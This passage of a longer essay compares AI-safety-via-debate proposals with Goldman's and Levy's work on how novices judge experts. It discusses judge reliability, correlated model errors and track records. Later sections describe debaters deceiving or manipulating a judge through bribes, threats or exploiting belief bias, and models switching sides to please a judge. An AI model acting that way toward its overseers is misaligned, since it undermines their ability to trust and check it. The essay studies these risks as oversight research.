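The debate theorem replaces the older assumption of an honest server with a zero-sum reward and optimal play, so neither debater has to be honest. Bob points out a false half of Alice's count because doing so wins him the game, whether or not he cares about the truth. Not needing honesty is an advantage if a designer can train debaters who play well enough, but optimal play requires much more skill than honesty alone.

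### What the theorem assumes

The judge in the proof can read the whole question. Irving and colleagues also want people to judge debates about material that is too large to examine in full, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, so they let the debaters reveal small parts of it. These parts must be genuine. Two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin. In a debate about talc, they would have to show the judge a piece of the actual microscope image, because he could not check a description of it.

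With that extension, the argument requires:

- a judge who is right about the last claim
- optimal play
- debaters with unlimited computing power, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call too strong an assumption
- evidence that nobody can fake once a debater has revealed it

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity arguments as "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem gives them reason to hope that the strength of the AI systems, rather than the weakness of the judge, will limit what debate can achieve.

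## Does the judge assess the argument or the debaters?

A judge who rules for Alice in the prime-counting debate comes to believe there are six primes below 16 without counting them. His belief could rest on her argument, on what he thinks of the debaters, or on both. Published work doesn't seem to classify his reasons in Goldman's terms, so one has to infer the answer from Goldman's definitions and the rules of the game.

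### What the judge can say for himself

Goldman distinguishes direct from indirect justification by how a hearer could defend his belief. If his justification is direct, he could say that he sees for himself that the argument is good. If it is indirect, he could say that the way the expert argued suggests she knows more than her opponent.

The judge can't honestly say that she assessed the argument directly. Suppose Alice says that six of 16 numbers are prime, Bob steers the debate to 15, and Alice correctly says that 15 isn't prime. The judge has then tested only one of the 16 numbers on which Alice's total depends.

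The indirect answer doesn't fit either, since neither debater has more expertise if they are copies of one system. The judge can still have a good reason to accept Alice's total. It has three parts:

1. The last claim is true, because he tested 15 himself.
2. The rules connect that claim to the total, because Bob could have followed any wrong half down to a false claim.
3. Bob is able enough to have found a wrong half if there had been one.

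The first part is direct justification for a very small claim. The judge can work out the second for himself too, as long as he can add and knows how the game rewards its players. But the third part is a belief about a debater. The judge relies on Bob to have objected if Alice was wrong about any of the numbers the judge didn't test. This resembles what Goldman calls R*, a reason to think that a good case exists, held by someone who doesn't have the case himself. So part of the judge's justification is indirect.

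Unlike Goldman's novice, the judge doesn't need to compare the two debaters, but he does need the loser to be skilled if he is to learn much from the result. If Alice loses, for example, her false last claim counts against her total only if she wouldn't have made it by mistake while defending a true total.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described what goes wrong when the opponent is too weak. Suppose one debater says there are no black swans, when there is exactly one in the world. The right reply is to point to that swan, but if the opponent isn't strong enough to find it, the false claim goes unanswered.

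How much this matters depends on how often the opponent finds such flaws. Suppose that half of all opening claims are true, that true claims always survive, and that the opponent exposes nine out of ten false ones. The probability that a surviving claim is true is then 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. If the opponent exposes only half of the false claims, the probability falls to about 67%, and if it exposes one in ten, to about 53%. The judge may read the same transcript in all three cases.

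### What a game of Go can show

Irving and colleagues make two comparisons with Go. In one, as in their AlphaZero example, two players settle which side a position favors by playing it out, and the judge only has to count the score. In the other, an amateur watches two professionals play a single game and concludes that the winner is probably the better player, even though he can't evaluate their moves.

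"AI Safety via Debate" presents its second Go comparison as analogous to its first, but the amateur learns about the position in the first and about the players in the second. The second is Goldman's indirect inference, with a game of Go in place of an exchange of evidence and rebuttals. It may even be safer, because a player can't fake the final score as an expert can fake a rebuttal.

One game is rarely good evidence of both which side the position favored and which player is stronger. Suppose that a position is as likely to favor Black as White, and that the favored side wins 90% of games between equally strong professionals. If two such professionals play and Black wins, it is 90% likely that the position favored Black. Now suppose that Black's player is so much stronger that he wins 95% of games from positions that favor Black and 85% from positions that favor White. His win makes it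 only about 53% likely (0.95/1.80) that the position favored Black, so the amateur learns little about the position from it.

A debate judge wants to learn about the question, so he wants evenly matched debaters. Irving and colleagues say their method relies on debaters being evenly matched, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. But two beginners at Go are also evenly matched, and their game is poor evidence about the opening position. If the debaters are equal, the judge knows that Alice didn't win by being the better debater, but not whether Bob was good enough to find her mistakes.

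Irving and colleagues also point out that an amateur can easily tell who won a game but has trouble telling which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game. Similarly, the judge of a debate finds out which answer to accept but may never find out why it is right.

### Nine points unanswered

A novice who counts rebuttals, as in the example of the expert who never answers, can reach the opposite verdict from a debate judge. Suppose that Alice gives ten reasons to think a bottle of talc contained asbestos. Bob ignores nine of them and disproves the tenth by showing that a laboratory record she cited is about a different bottle. The novice favors Alice because Bob left nine of her reasons unanswered. Under the rules that Irving and colleagues intend, Bob wins because he has to expose only one flaw, however many arguments Alice gave.

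Under the one-flaw rule, Alice loses if Bob refutes any one of her points. "AI Safety via Debate" contrasts this with competitive debating, which penalizes speakers who leave any of the other side's arguments unanswered. That penalty gives a speaker a reason to make more points than her opponent has time to address. Under the one-flaw rule, every extra point is a risk because it gives Bob another target. The rule also keeps the debate short, since Bob can go straight to Alice's weakest point and the judge doesn't have to follow the others.

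The judge can learn very little from Bob's silence about the other nine points, because Bob had no reason to spend a turn on them even if they were false too. If Bob had challenged the tenth point and failed, the judge could have learned more from his silence about the rest, because an able opponent picks the point he has the best chance of refuting.

Whether the judge should also reject Alice's conclusion depends on how her points support it. If they are ten steps of one proof, one false step makes the whole proof fail. If they are ten particles that she says are asbestos, and one turns out to be a talc flake, the bottle still contained asbestos if she was right about any of the others. The one-flaw rule gives Bob the win even then, because a debater who expects to lose over a single false point will leave it out.

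Irving and colleagues would let the judge punish a debater whose opponent has shown her to be misleading, even if the result doesn't answer the original question. This isn't a problem under optimal play, because a debater with a good case would have made only points she could defend. With ordinary debaters, the judge may know that one of them said something false and still not know the answer to the question.

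People may also resist the rule. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. If the opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one, so Irving and colleagues think judges may need explicit instructions.

They are less sure of the rule when an argument builds a strong case out of many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose that each of Alice's ten points would, on its own, move the judge from 50% to 60%. If the points are independent, they multiply his odds by 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58, and bring him to 98%. If Bob refutes one point, the factor falls to about 38 and the judge is still at 97%, so the refutation hardly changes what the evidence supports.

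Irving and colleagues' remedy is to make the debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated it. If Alice says 60%, Bob has to show that 60% is too high, which is much harder to check than whether a record is about the right bottle. They also suggest that one debater could summarize all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the way the parts combine is simple, as with addition in the prime count, but they don't know whether it works in general. They want to see experiments before relying much on such debates, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

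### An inference in words the judge doesn't know

Sometimes the judge can check the last step without understanding what it says. In another example from Irving and colleagues, the debaters argue about a mathematical proof that is thousands of pages long. Alice says that it is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about a single inference, which might come from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics:

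1. The free functor from sets to groups is a left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. A forgetful functor has only one left adjoint.
4. So there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

Alice accepts the first three statements and calls the fourth false. Someone who has never heard of a functor can still see that she is wrong, because the same reasoning applies to a sport: the champion is the fastest runner in a race, there was only one race, and a race has only one fastest runner, so there is only one champion. Alice can't defend herself by rejecting the earlier statements one after another, because she has already said where the *first* mistake is.

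In Goldman's terms, these statements are semantically esoteric for the judge. He can still assess how well the premises support the conclusion, even though he doesn't understand them, so he has half of a direct justification. That is enough to rule against Alice, since she has contradicted herself whether or not the premises are true. But to conclude that the lemma is sound, he also needs the premises to be true, and he relies on Alice to have rejected any false ones.

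Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and that unease is justified. When mathematicians call a left adjoint unique, they mean that any two candidates have exactly the same structure, not that only one exists. The inference is safe if "only one" has the same sense throughout. A judge who knows none of the words would not notice if a debater switched senses halfway, and would depend on the other debater to point it out.

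They raise a related worry about debates so long that the judge can follow only three statements at a time. The theorem still holds for such a judge, but they think people might make more mistakes. A judge can also go wrong before the argument gets difficult. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described an informal debate in which he defended the true answer to a question in theoretical computer science. He found it much harder to defend because the judge had misunderstood how he framed the question and nobody corrected the mistake.

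### Levy's objection

Levy argues in *No Trespassing!* that novices cannot use Goldman's criteria to escape skepticism, because applying them takes expertise. He starts from *epistemic trespassing*, in which an expert in one field settles a question in another by relying on her own assessment. For example, someone who knows how viruses evolve will typically lack the competence to say whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Many philosophers regard a trespasser's judgments as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who picks a side in a long-running expert dispute does the same thing with even less preparation. The novice would have to understand the issues to tell which expert has argued better, and not just more smoothly. Levy makes similar arguments about Goldman's other kinds of evidence.

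Levy thinks people use these criteria to *extend* trust that they already have. He doesn't deny that they gain knowledge by trusting experts. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust people with degrees from them, while someone who trusts other institutions will trust the people those institutions endorse. Both have checked credentials, so the check can't show whose trust is well placed, and it least helps a person who has no idea whom to trust. If Levy is right, Goldman hasn't answered Hardwig, because Goldman's novice still needs to have trusted the right people from the start.

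Levy is writing about human experts, and no published reply seems to address whether his objection applies to a debate that ends in a claim the judge can check. The objection does not apply to that last claim, because the judge can check by division that 15 is not prime, however polished the argument that it is. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley allow that a trespasser with relevant skills and evidence has some defense, but they add that he also needs a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. The judge has the skill and the evidence for the last step of the prime count.

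Levy himself notes that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, because a novice can build on what the experts agree about. The judge in the debate game does this at every turn, since Bob's choice of what to challenge leaves less to consider.

Levy grants that some experts' records are easy for a novice to check, but he says that disputes with such records tend not to last, so a novice who is still in doubt will usually find that the useful evidence has already settled what it can. This argument is less convincing for the debate game. A public dispute can last for decades, even if there is a checkable disagreement underneath, because nobody makes the two sides narrow it down. In a debate over a long prime count, the judge can check nothing of substance in the opening claims, but the rules make the debaters narrow their disagreement to something he can check.

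Some disputes never reach such a point. Levy discusses the dispute over whether COVID lockdowns did more good than harm, which depends partly on how many people die because of a slower economy. Researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected deaths. One group attributed at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America to it, and another attributed more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. Yet other evidence suggests that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession. Two debaters could narrow the lockdown question to one of these estimates, and then to a choice of statistical method, without reaching anything the judge could check. He would then be choosing between experts, as Levy describes.

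Even when the judge can look up a fact, they may have to trust the source. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving imagined a debate about whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP. One debater gives a false definition of NP, and the other sends the judge to Wikipedia. This settles the definition only if the judge already trusts Wikipedia.

### Would an able opponent have objected?

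Levy's objection is strongest against the judge's third reason, the belief that an able opponent would have challenged any other false step. The judge seems to need expertise he lacks in order to know how well Bob can search a long proof for mistakes.

Levy's later work suggests a defense. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (2026), Levy replies to the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, who holds that laypeople can justifiably trust experts only if the experts respond to objections, including poor ones. Levy points out that people who can't tell a good objection from a bad one can't tell a good answer from a bad one either. Adapting an idea of the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, he says they can instead reason that if an objection were good, the experts would have dealt with it by now. This is reasonable if the experts reliably address objections that deserve it and change their minds when they should,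 and if news of the change would reach the layperson.

The judge likewise believes that if another step were false, Bob would have challenged it by now. In one respect the judge is better off than Levy's layperson, who can't count on hearing about every change in expert opinion. If archaeologists and geologists revised the date of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, for example, most people might never find out. The judge hears every challenge Bob makes, and Bob has a reason to make one because he wins if it succeeds.

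But Levy grants that this kind of support depends on whether the experts are reliable, not on whether the layperson can tell. Someone who uses the thought to dismiss bad objections to good science may have the same evidence, from his own point of view, as someone who uses it to dismiss good objections to bad science. Similarly, if two judges see Alice's claim survive, one with an able Bob and the other with a feeble one, only the first has strong support for believing it. Goldman wants a novice to have reasons of his own, so the judge needs some evidence of Bob's ability, and Bob's failure to find a mistake doesn't provide it alone.

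## Which of Goldman's other four kinds of evidence does the debate game contain?

A judge who relies on Bob to catch Alice's mistakes needs evidence that Bob can catch them, and a single debate provides little. Goldman's novice can look beyond the debate to find out how many other experts take each side, what qualified people think of the two speakers, what each speaker stands to gain, and how often each has been right before. Irving and colleagues don't discuss these four kinds of evidence, so any comparison between them and the rules of the debate game is an inference.

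### Agreement

If nine out of ten mineralogists sided with one of the talc witnesses, a juror would probably believe her. Goldman thinks the juror should first ask how the nine reached their opinions. They might be like the followers of a guru, who believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing his followers, however many there are.

Being reliable isn't enough to make someone's agreement count as further evidence. The guru's followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they share all his beliefs on the subject, yet their agreement adds nothing to his word. So although the nine mineralogists are trained experts, and people who repeat rumors have no record of being right, that difference doesn't by itself make the mineralogists' agreement further evidence.

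Goldman shows this with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the evidence is that expert X believes a claim H. The ratio is

P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H),

where P means "the probability that" and the vertical bar means "given". If expert Y believes H as well, the novice multiplies this by another ratio:

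P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H).

This is the factor that Y's opinion adds. Suppose X would believe H with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Her opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a novice's probability for H from 50% to 80%. How much Y's opinion adds depends on how Y came to agree.

| Expert Y | Probability that Y agrees with X if H is true | Probability that Y agrees with X if H is false | Factor Y adds | Combined ratio | Probability of H, from even odds |
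|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of X and equally reliable | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 94% |
| Partly dependent on X | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 6 | 86% |
| A copy of X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Follows X 40% of the time, right or wrong | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 80% |

Goldman calls an expert like Y in the bottom row a *non-discriminating reflector* of X. Y often disagrees with X, but is just as likely to agree with her when she is wrong as when she is right, so Y's agreement is no evidence that she is right.

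For Y's opinion to count, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right. For example, Y might have run a separate experiment. Or Y might have started from X's reasons, looked for objections X never considered, and accepted H only after answering them.

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. On these figures, three independent experts have a combined ratio of 64, while a guru with a thousand followers has a ratio of 4. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't think a novice should trust the creationists more, because he assumes they depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

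A novice often does not know how the experts formed their views. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that the novice may then treat their opinions as independent until he learns otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field very often share influences, even if they never influence each other.

Coady argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and the rumor are unconvincing examples. But Coady thinks the economics of *information cascades*, in which people follow earlier choices instead of using their own evidence, reveals an important truth behind them. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett considers whether a novice should have expected the experts to agree. If the novice could have predicted with certainty that twenty experts would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief carries only as much weight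 as one expert's.

### When the debaters are copies of one model

Alice and Bob dispute only a few of the claims that come up in a debate, and the judge may treat the rest as agreed. But if Alice and Bob are copies of one model, their agreement looks like that between a guru and a follower. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) for both debaters as an easy way to match them in strength, but this also means the debaters are likely to share false beliefs.

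Unlike a guru's follower, Bob has a reason to disagree. He wins if he exposes a false claim that matters to Alice's case, so he has a motive to examine her reasons critically. Such examination is one way an expert's agreement can count as evidence, even if the expert started from someone else's opinion. But a motive to object doesn't give Bob any knowledge that Alice lacks.

Opposed rewards should therefore expose lies more reliably than honest mistakes. Bob knows what Alice knows, so he probably knows when she is lying, but if she is mistaken, he probably is too. Suppose that Bob accepts all her true claims, one in ten of her lies and nine in ten of her mistakes. His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 10 for truth over a lie, but only about 1.1 for truth over a mistake.

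Irving and colleagues also propose letting each debater see the other's activations, the values the network computes while producing its statements. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. It would not help with a mistake that neither copy recognizes.

Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. If the judge is already sure of a falsehood that helps Alice, Bob may decide that challenging it would waste a turn, even if he knows it is false. The judge may then take the debaters' silence as agreement, when they are silent because of what he already believes.

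Using two different models instead helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they share a developer or base architecture. Errors are also more correlated among more accurate models, so better debaters may be worse at noticing each other's mistakes.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies made predictions on 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. For human forecasters, it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But people face surprises too, and their errors still seem less alike. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research.

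*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

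The 98.4% figure suggests that a debate between different models might sometimes do better than a vote. One model with the right answer loses a vote to 14 that share a mistake, but in a debate it could persuade a judge who was able to recognize a good argument. Two copies of the same model would never have this disagreement, so the designer would have to use different models and match their strength in some other way.

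### Appraisals and credentials

Goldman's novice can also ask third parties what they think of an expert, or check the expert's degrees, licenses and work experience. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a university certifies a student when it is satisfied that she has mastered the field's methods and accepts what the field regards as its basic facts. Credentials therefore have the same weakness as numbers, since a guru could found a school and give his followers degrees.

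Goldman also cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically very doubtful despite their many credentials. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, points out that companies have set up peer-reviewed journals to make friendly experts look better qualified. A novice can see that someone has a credential but may not know how reliable it is. Even a good credential is weak evidence that an expert is telling him what she really believes.

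The formal debate game doesn't include credentials for the debaters. If the debaters are copies of each other, any appraisal of one would apply equally to the other, so it couldn't help the judge choose between them. An appraisal of their competence could still help the judge decide how much to rely on the result.

In practice, Alice might tell the judge that Bob is unreliable. But she wins if the judge believes this appraisal, so the judge would have to treat it like any other disputed claim.

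Irving and colleagues suggest asking several judges and taking a majority vote. Unlike Goldman's third parties, these judges assess the debate rather than the debaters' competence, and they may know no more about the subject than the original judge. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because a common prejudice misleads them, the majority is right only about 35% of the time.

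They also suggest giving more weight to better judges. A designer might identify these judges by testing for qualities such as open-mindedness, which one study linked to less belief bias, or by checking how often each judge agrees with the majority. This in effect gives credentials to the listener instead of the speakers. Agreement with the majority is a poor credential if most of the judges share a prejudice, because those judges will get the most weight.

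AI judges have similar problems with independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and estimated that together they gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This matches a standard formula for averages, in which *n* judges whose errors have correlation *r* are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The paper also found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges it tested, including judges from different providers.

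The designer may have another reason to use AI judges. Irving and colleagues expect that people won't have time to judge every debate, so they propose training a model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates. The better the model predicts those verdicts, the more it resembles a guru's follower. If it always gave the same verdict as a particular person, hearing from both would provide no more evidence than hearing from one.

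### Interests and biases

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it is common sense to trust the other. Goldman accepts this and adds that interests can also distort an honest opinion. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

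The companies may have sponsored studies mainly of drugs they expected to do well, so the gap doesn't prove that money affected anyone's judgment. Either way, a reader learns little from a favorable conclusion in a company's study that he couldn't have guessed from the funding, since only 5% of such studies reached an unfavorable one.

Both talc witnesses earned money by testifying, so a juror had no disinterested expert to trust. Goldman thinks a novice can still use a substantial difference between two experts' interests as evidence. Guerrero is less hopeful. He describes *strategic expertise contexts*, in which the novice knows that an expert knows more than he does and that her interests differ enough from his to give him some reason for distrust. Salespeople, politicians and doctors explaining a bad outcome can put him in this position. Guerrero thinks disclosing those interests helps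 little when every expert has them, because the novice already knows that they do.

The judge of a debate is in a strategic expertise context too. He wants the right answer, while Alice and Bob both want to win. Because the game is zero-sum, their interests are equally strong and directly opposed, so the judge can't use those interests to decide whom to trust.

The debaters choose their own answers, so neither is tied to a side as a company's witness is. This removes one kind of interest, but it doesn't give either debater an interest in the truth for its own sake. If a false answer is easier to defend in front of a particular judge, both have a reason to choose it.

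Experimenters often take away this freedom. In their first experiment, Irving and colleagues assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, to see whether honesty would win. Under such rules, one debater has the same problem as a hired witness with a bad case. The judge still can't tell which debater that is from their interests, because both gain equally from winning.

Guerrero suggests changing experts' incentives so that the novice doesn't have to trust them as much. In one of his examples, the officials responsible for making a Chinese airline's computers safe for the year 2000 were on one of its planes at midnight, so they had a good reason to make sure the computers worked. Such incentives need an outcome the novice can observe, and they can fail if they reward the wrong outcome. For example, executives whose pay depends on the share price may commit fraud to raise it.

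The debate game is the same kind of incentive scheme, since the debaters' reward depends on the judge's verdict. In the prime-counting debate, the verdict depends on whether a number such as 15 is prime, so the reward is hard to get dishonestly. If the verdict instead depends on which debater made the better impression, the debaters have a reason to try to impress the judge, much as the executives try to raise the share price.

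### A bias that both sides share

Goldman worries more about biases shared across a field than about individual experts' financial interests, partly because a novice has trouble seeing the shared biases. Researchers in a field that excludes certain viewpoints may not collect some relevant evidence, or may not see why it matters. Researchers who compete for funding may also exaggerate how strongly their evidence supports their findings, especially to outsiders. If most experts in the field have the same bias, consulting more of them won't reveal it.

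Two copies of one model could share a bias because they have had the same training. If Alice exaggerates the evidence for her answer, Bob can win by pointing this out, since their rewards are opposed. But neither can mention a whole body of evidence that their training data left out.

Researchers from a neighboring field may notice what human experts have overlooked, although Goldman thinks a novice would find it hard to weigh their criticism. A debate between two copies of the same model includes no such outsider unless the designer adds one. Even a debater from a different developer may not be enough of an outsider, because different models often make the same mistakes.

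### Track records

Goldman thinks that experts' past success may be the novice's best source of evidence. To use it, he has to know which of an expert's past answers were right. He has no usable opinions in her field, but people may be able to check an answer later, as with the forecast of the 2130 eclipse. If a forecaster is right again and again, people can conclude that she has information and methods they lack, without learning any astronomy.

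Most checks don't take so long. A driver who can't repair a car can tell whether it runs after a mechanic has worked on it. Luck is also a poor explanation for some successes. A doctor may have to choose among tens of thousands of medicines, and guessing the one right drug out of 10,000 is slightly less likely than correctly calling 13 coin tosses in a row.

Track records also make other kinds of evidence more useful. Once a few experts have proved themselves, a novice has some reason to trust the people they trained and those whose competence they vouch for. Goldman thinks this can give the novice grounds for relying on credentials and on the number of experts on each side.

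The records are hard to get. A juror can't leave the courtroom to investigate how often each witness has been right. Guerrero adds that many experts have no accessible record, and that some fields have no accepted measure of success. He also distinguishes a record of being right from a record of honesty, such as whether an expert has faked data or sold her opinion. A novice ideally needs both, because a very able expert may still mislead him. Guerrero proposes a public database of both kinds of record. Courts and news organizations could select suitable experts from it at random, which would make it harder to pick experts who say what someone wants to hear.

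A single debate game contains no track records. Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game. Debaters could use information from past debates, but because the game is zero-sum, this doesn't change optimal play. The formal judge never sees how earlier debates ended. Even if he did, a record of wins would be useless when the debaters are copies of the same model, because each debate adds one win and one loss to the model's record, keeping it at 50%.

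A researcher can instead test the whole procedure on questions with known answers. Because the researcher has the answer key, questions that are esoteric for the judge are exoteric for the researcher. An eclipse forecast becomes checkable as time passes, whereas an answer in a debate test is checkable from the start, but only by someone other than the judge. Some of the tests in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* create this gap in knowledge by letting the debaters read an article that the judge can't see.

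*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes earlier experiments as comparing judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy after consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate helps a weak judge decide which answers deserve a reward during training. The resulting record shows how a particular combination of debaters, judge, rules and questions performs, not how reliable Alice or Bob is.

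Such a record can still be valuable. Suppose a debate procedure has correctly answered 80 of 100 questions that each had two possible answers, and is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. Its verdict on a similar question has a likelihood ratio of about 4, the same as expert X's opinion. Someone can rely on the verdict without knowing which debater is more trustworthy, just as he could rely on a usually accurate court without knowing which witnesses to believe.

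But a track record is useful only if the new question is similar enough to the old ones. Researchers can test debate only on questions that somebody can answer, while its designers want to use it on questions that nobody can. An astronomer's past eclipse predictions are much more similar to her next one. The debaters may also be stronger than the ones tested. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier research on four oversight games, including debate, in which success rates fell as the supervised AI system became stronger. A record from weaker debaters could therefore make debate seem more reliable than it is.

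### The five sources compared

The debate game turns the experts' arguments into a formal procedure and leaves out their track records. Judging by his assessment, Goldman would recommend nearly the opposite, because he thinks track records may be the best evidence and that inferring expertise from an expert's performance is delicate. Guerrero trusts performance even less, because a coach can teach an expert to answer every objection confidently.

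| Source of evidence | Goldman's assessment | In the formal debate game | What a designer could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Doing better in the exchange can be a sign of expertise, but is delicate to use | Central, with rules that narrow the dispute to something the judge can check | Penalties for misleading arguments |
| Agreement | Adds weight only if the experts are at least partly independent | Weak evidence if the debaters are copies, though opposed rewards help against lies | Debaters that make different mistakes |
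| Appraisals | A form of agreement, with the same need for independence | Absent | Tests of the debaters' and judges' abilities |
| Interests and biases | Useful if one expert has more reason to mislead | The same interest in winning on both sides, so no help in choosing between them | Critics and evidence from outside the debaters' shared training |
| Track records | Possibly the best source, but often unavailable | Absent | Tests of the whole procedure on questions with known answers |

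## Does the original theorem rule out that the better debater wins with a false claim?

Goldman worries that a skilled debater can look like the one who is right. In an AI debate, a debater with a false claim could win in three ways. Her manner might sway the judge. The truthful debater might be less skilled and miss the winning reply. Or the false argument might be so intricate that nobody can find its flaw. The original theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so the last problem can't arise in it, but later theorems had to address it.

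### What perfect play rules out

If the judge is right about the last claim, a debater with a false claim cannot win against an opponent who plays optimally. If Alice says there are seven primes below 16, Bob can beat her however clever she is, because he has an answer to everything she could try. Similarly, someone who has learned to checkmate a lone king with a king and queen can do it against the world champion.

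Only the truthful debater has to play perfectly. The guarantee holds however skilled the opponent is, but one mistake by the truthful debater can undo it. Goldman's novice always has to consider that the loser might have been right but outclassed. The theorem rules this out when the truthful debater plays perfectly, but human experts make mistakes, and so will any AI system that somebody can build.

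### A judge whom polish cannot sway

The judge in the proof is an algorithm that the designer chooses to suit the question. For counting primes, the designer chooses one that adds numbers and tests whether a single number is prime, and eloquence affects neither task. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the judges in their model are limited but make no errors.

Optimal play depends on the judge. If the designer chose a judging algorithm that favored whoever used more technical terms, the best possible debaters would each try to use more of them than the other. The theorem assumes a judge who can't be swayed by polish, and it is no evidence that people are like that.

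Because of belief bias, Bob may be unable to correct a falsehood that the judge already believes. Irving and colleagues point out that Bob's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, and that he may never get to defend them because the debate follows a single line of argument.

A biased judge can get the wrong answer even if he handles every argument correctly. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a judge who updates his opinion on each piece of evidence. If the pieces are independent, each debater does best by presenting her strongest ones, and the judge multiplies his odds by a factor for each. Suppose that Alice is right and has three pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds in her favor by 4, while Bob has three that each halve them. Together they multiply the odds by 64/8, or 8. A judge who starts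 out 50% confident in Alice's answer ends at 89%, but one who starts at 10% ends at 47% and sides with Bob because of that initial opinion, even though Bob didn't debate better than Alice.

Besides combining several judges' verdicts and giving better judges more weight, Irving and colleagues suggest changing the conditions under which people judge. Asking people what is known, rather than what they believe, can raise their scores on science tests. Time pressure may make belief bias worse, though the findings are mixed. People might also improve with teaching or practice, or designers might find out which questions people judge badly and not rely on debate for those. These ideas are reasonable to try, but the evidence for them comes mostly from reasoning problems and science tests, where nobody was trying to exploit the bias. Optimal debaters would try to influence the judge's bias, and this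 helps only if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

Debaters may also adjust their answers to suit the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, gave four language models moral dilemmas and contentious questions of opinion. They found out which side each model favored, then described a judge who would probably hold the opposite view and let the model choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they changed sides much less often when they knew nothing about the judge. Debaters in the original game can also choose which answer to defend, and if both choose a false answer that the judge likes, neither defends the true one.

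### Manipulation

A debater might go further and manipulate the judge. Kovařík and Carey mention bribes and threats, which can work even if the debater can't carry them out, as long as the judge believes she can. Irving and colleagues consider an AI system that talks a person into doing something dangerous. They doubt that one short sentence could do it, so they propose keeping statements short. Alice would then need several turns, and Bob could win by pointing out what she was doing.

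In an online discussion of the proposal by Irving and colleagues, a commenter asked how anyone could know that Bob would recognize the attempt and convince the judge in time. One of the three researchers replied that he wasn't convinced debate would defend against this kind of attack. He thought short statements would help but not fix the problem.

Short statements also have a drawback. The same commenter imagined asking for a computer program. Because a good design takes a long time to explain, debaters might prefer programs with merits that are quick to demonstrate, such as speed. Irving granted that short debates favor some answers over others, but said this could also be called a bias toward answers people can be confident of.

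Irving and colleagues admit that training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. They rely on the opponent to make deception a losing strategy, and they note that systems trained in other ways can already learn to fool whatever rewards them. This is a fair reply, since an opponent with a motive to expose a trick is better than no opponent. But a trick may still work on the judge after the opponent has explained it, just as a juror may still like a charming witness after a lawyer has warned him about her charm.

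### Twenty rounds against a liar

The truthful debater might also lose because it is the weaker player. Irving and colleagues require roughly equal debaters for this reason, and the prime-counting game shows how much even a small weakness can matter.

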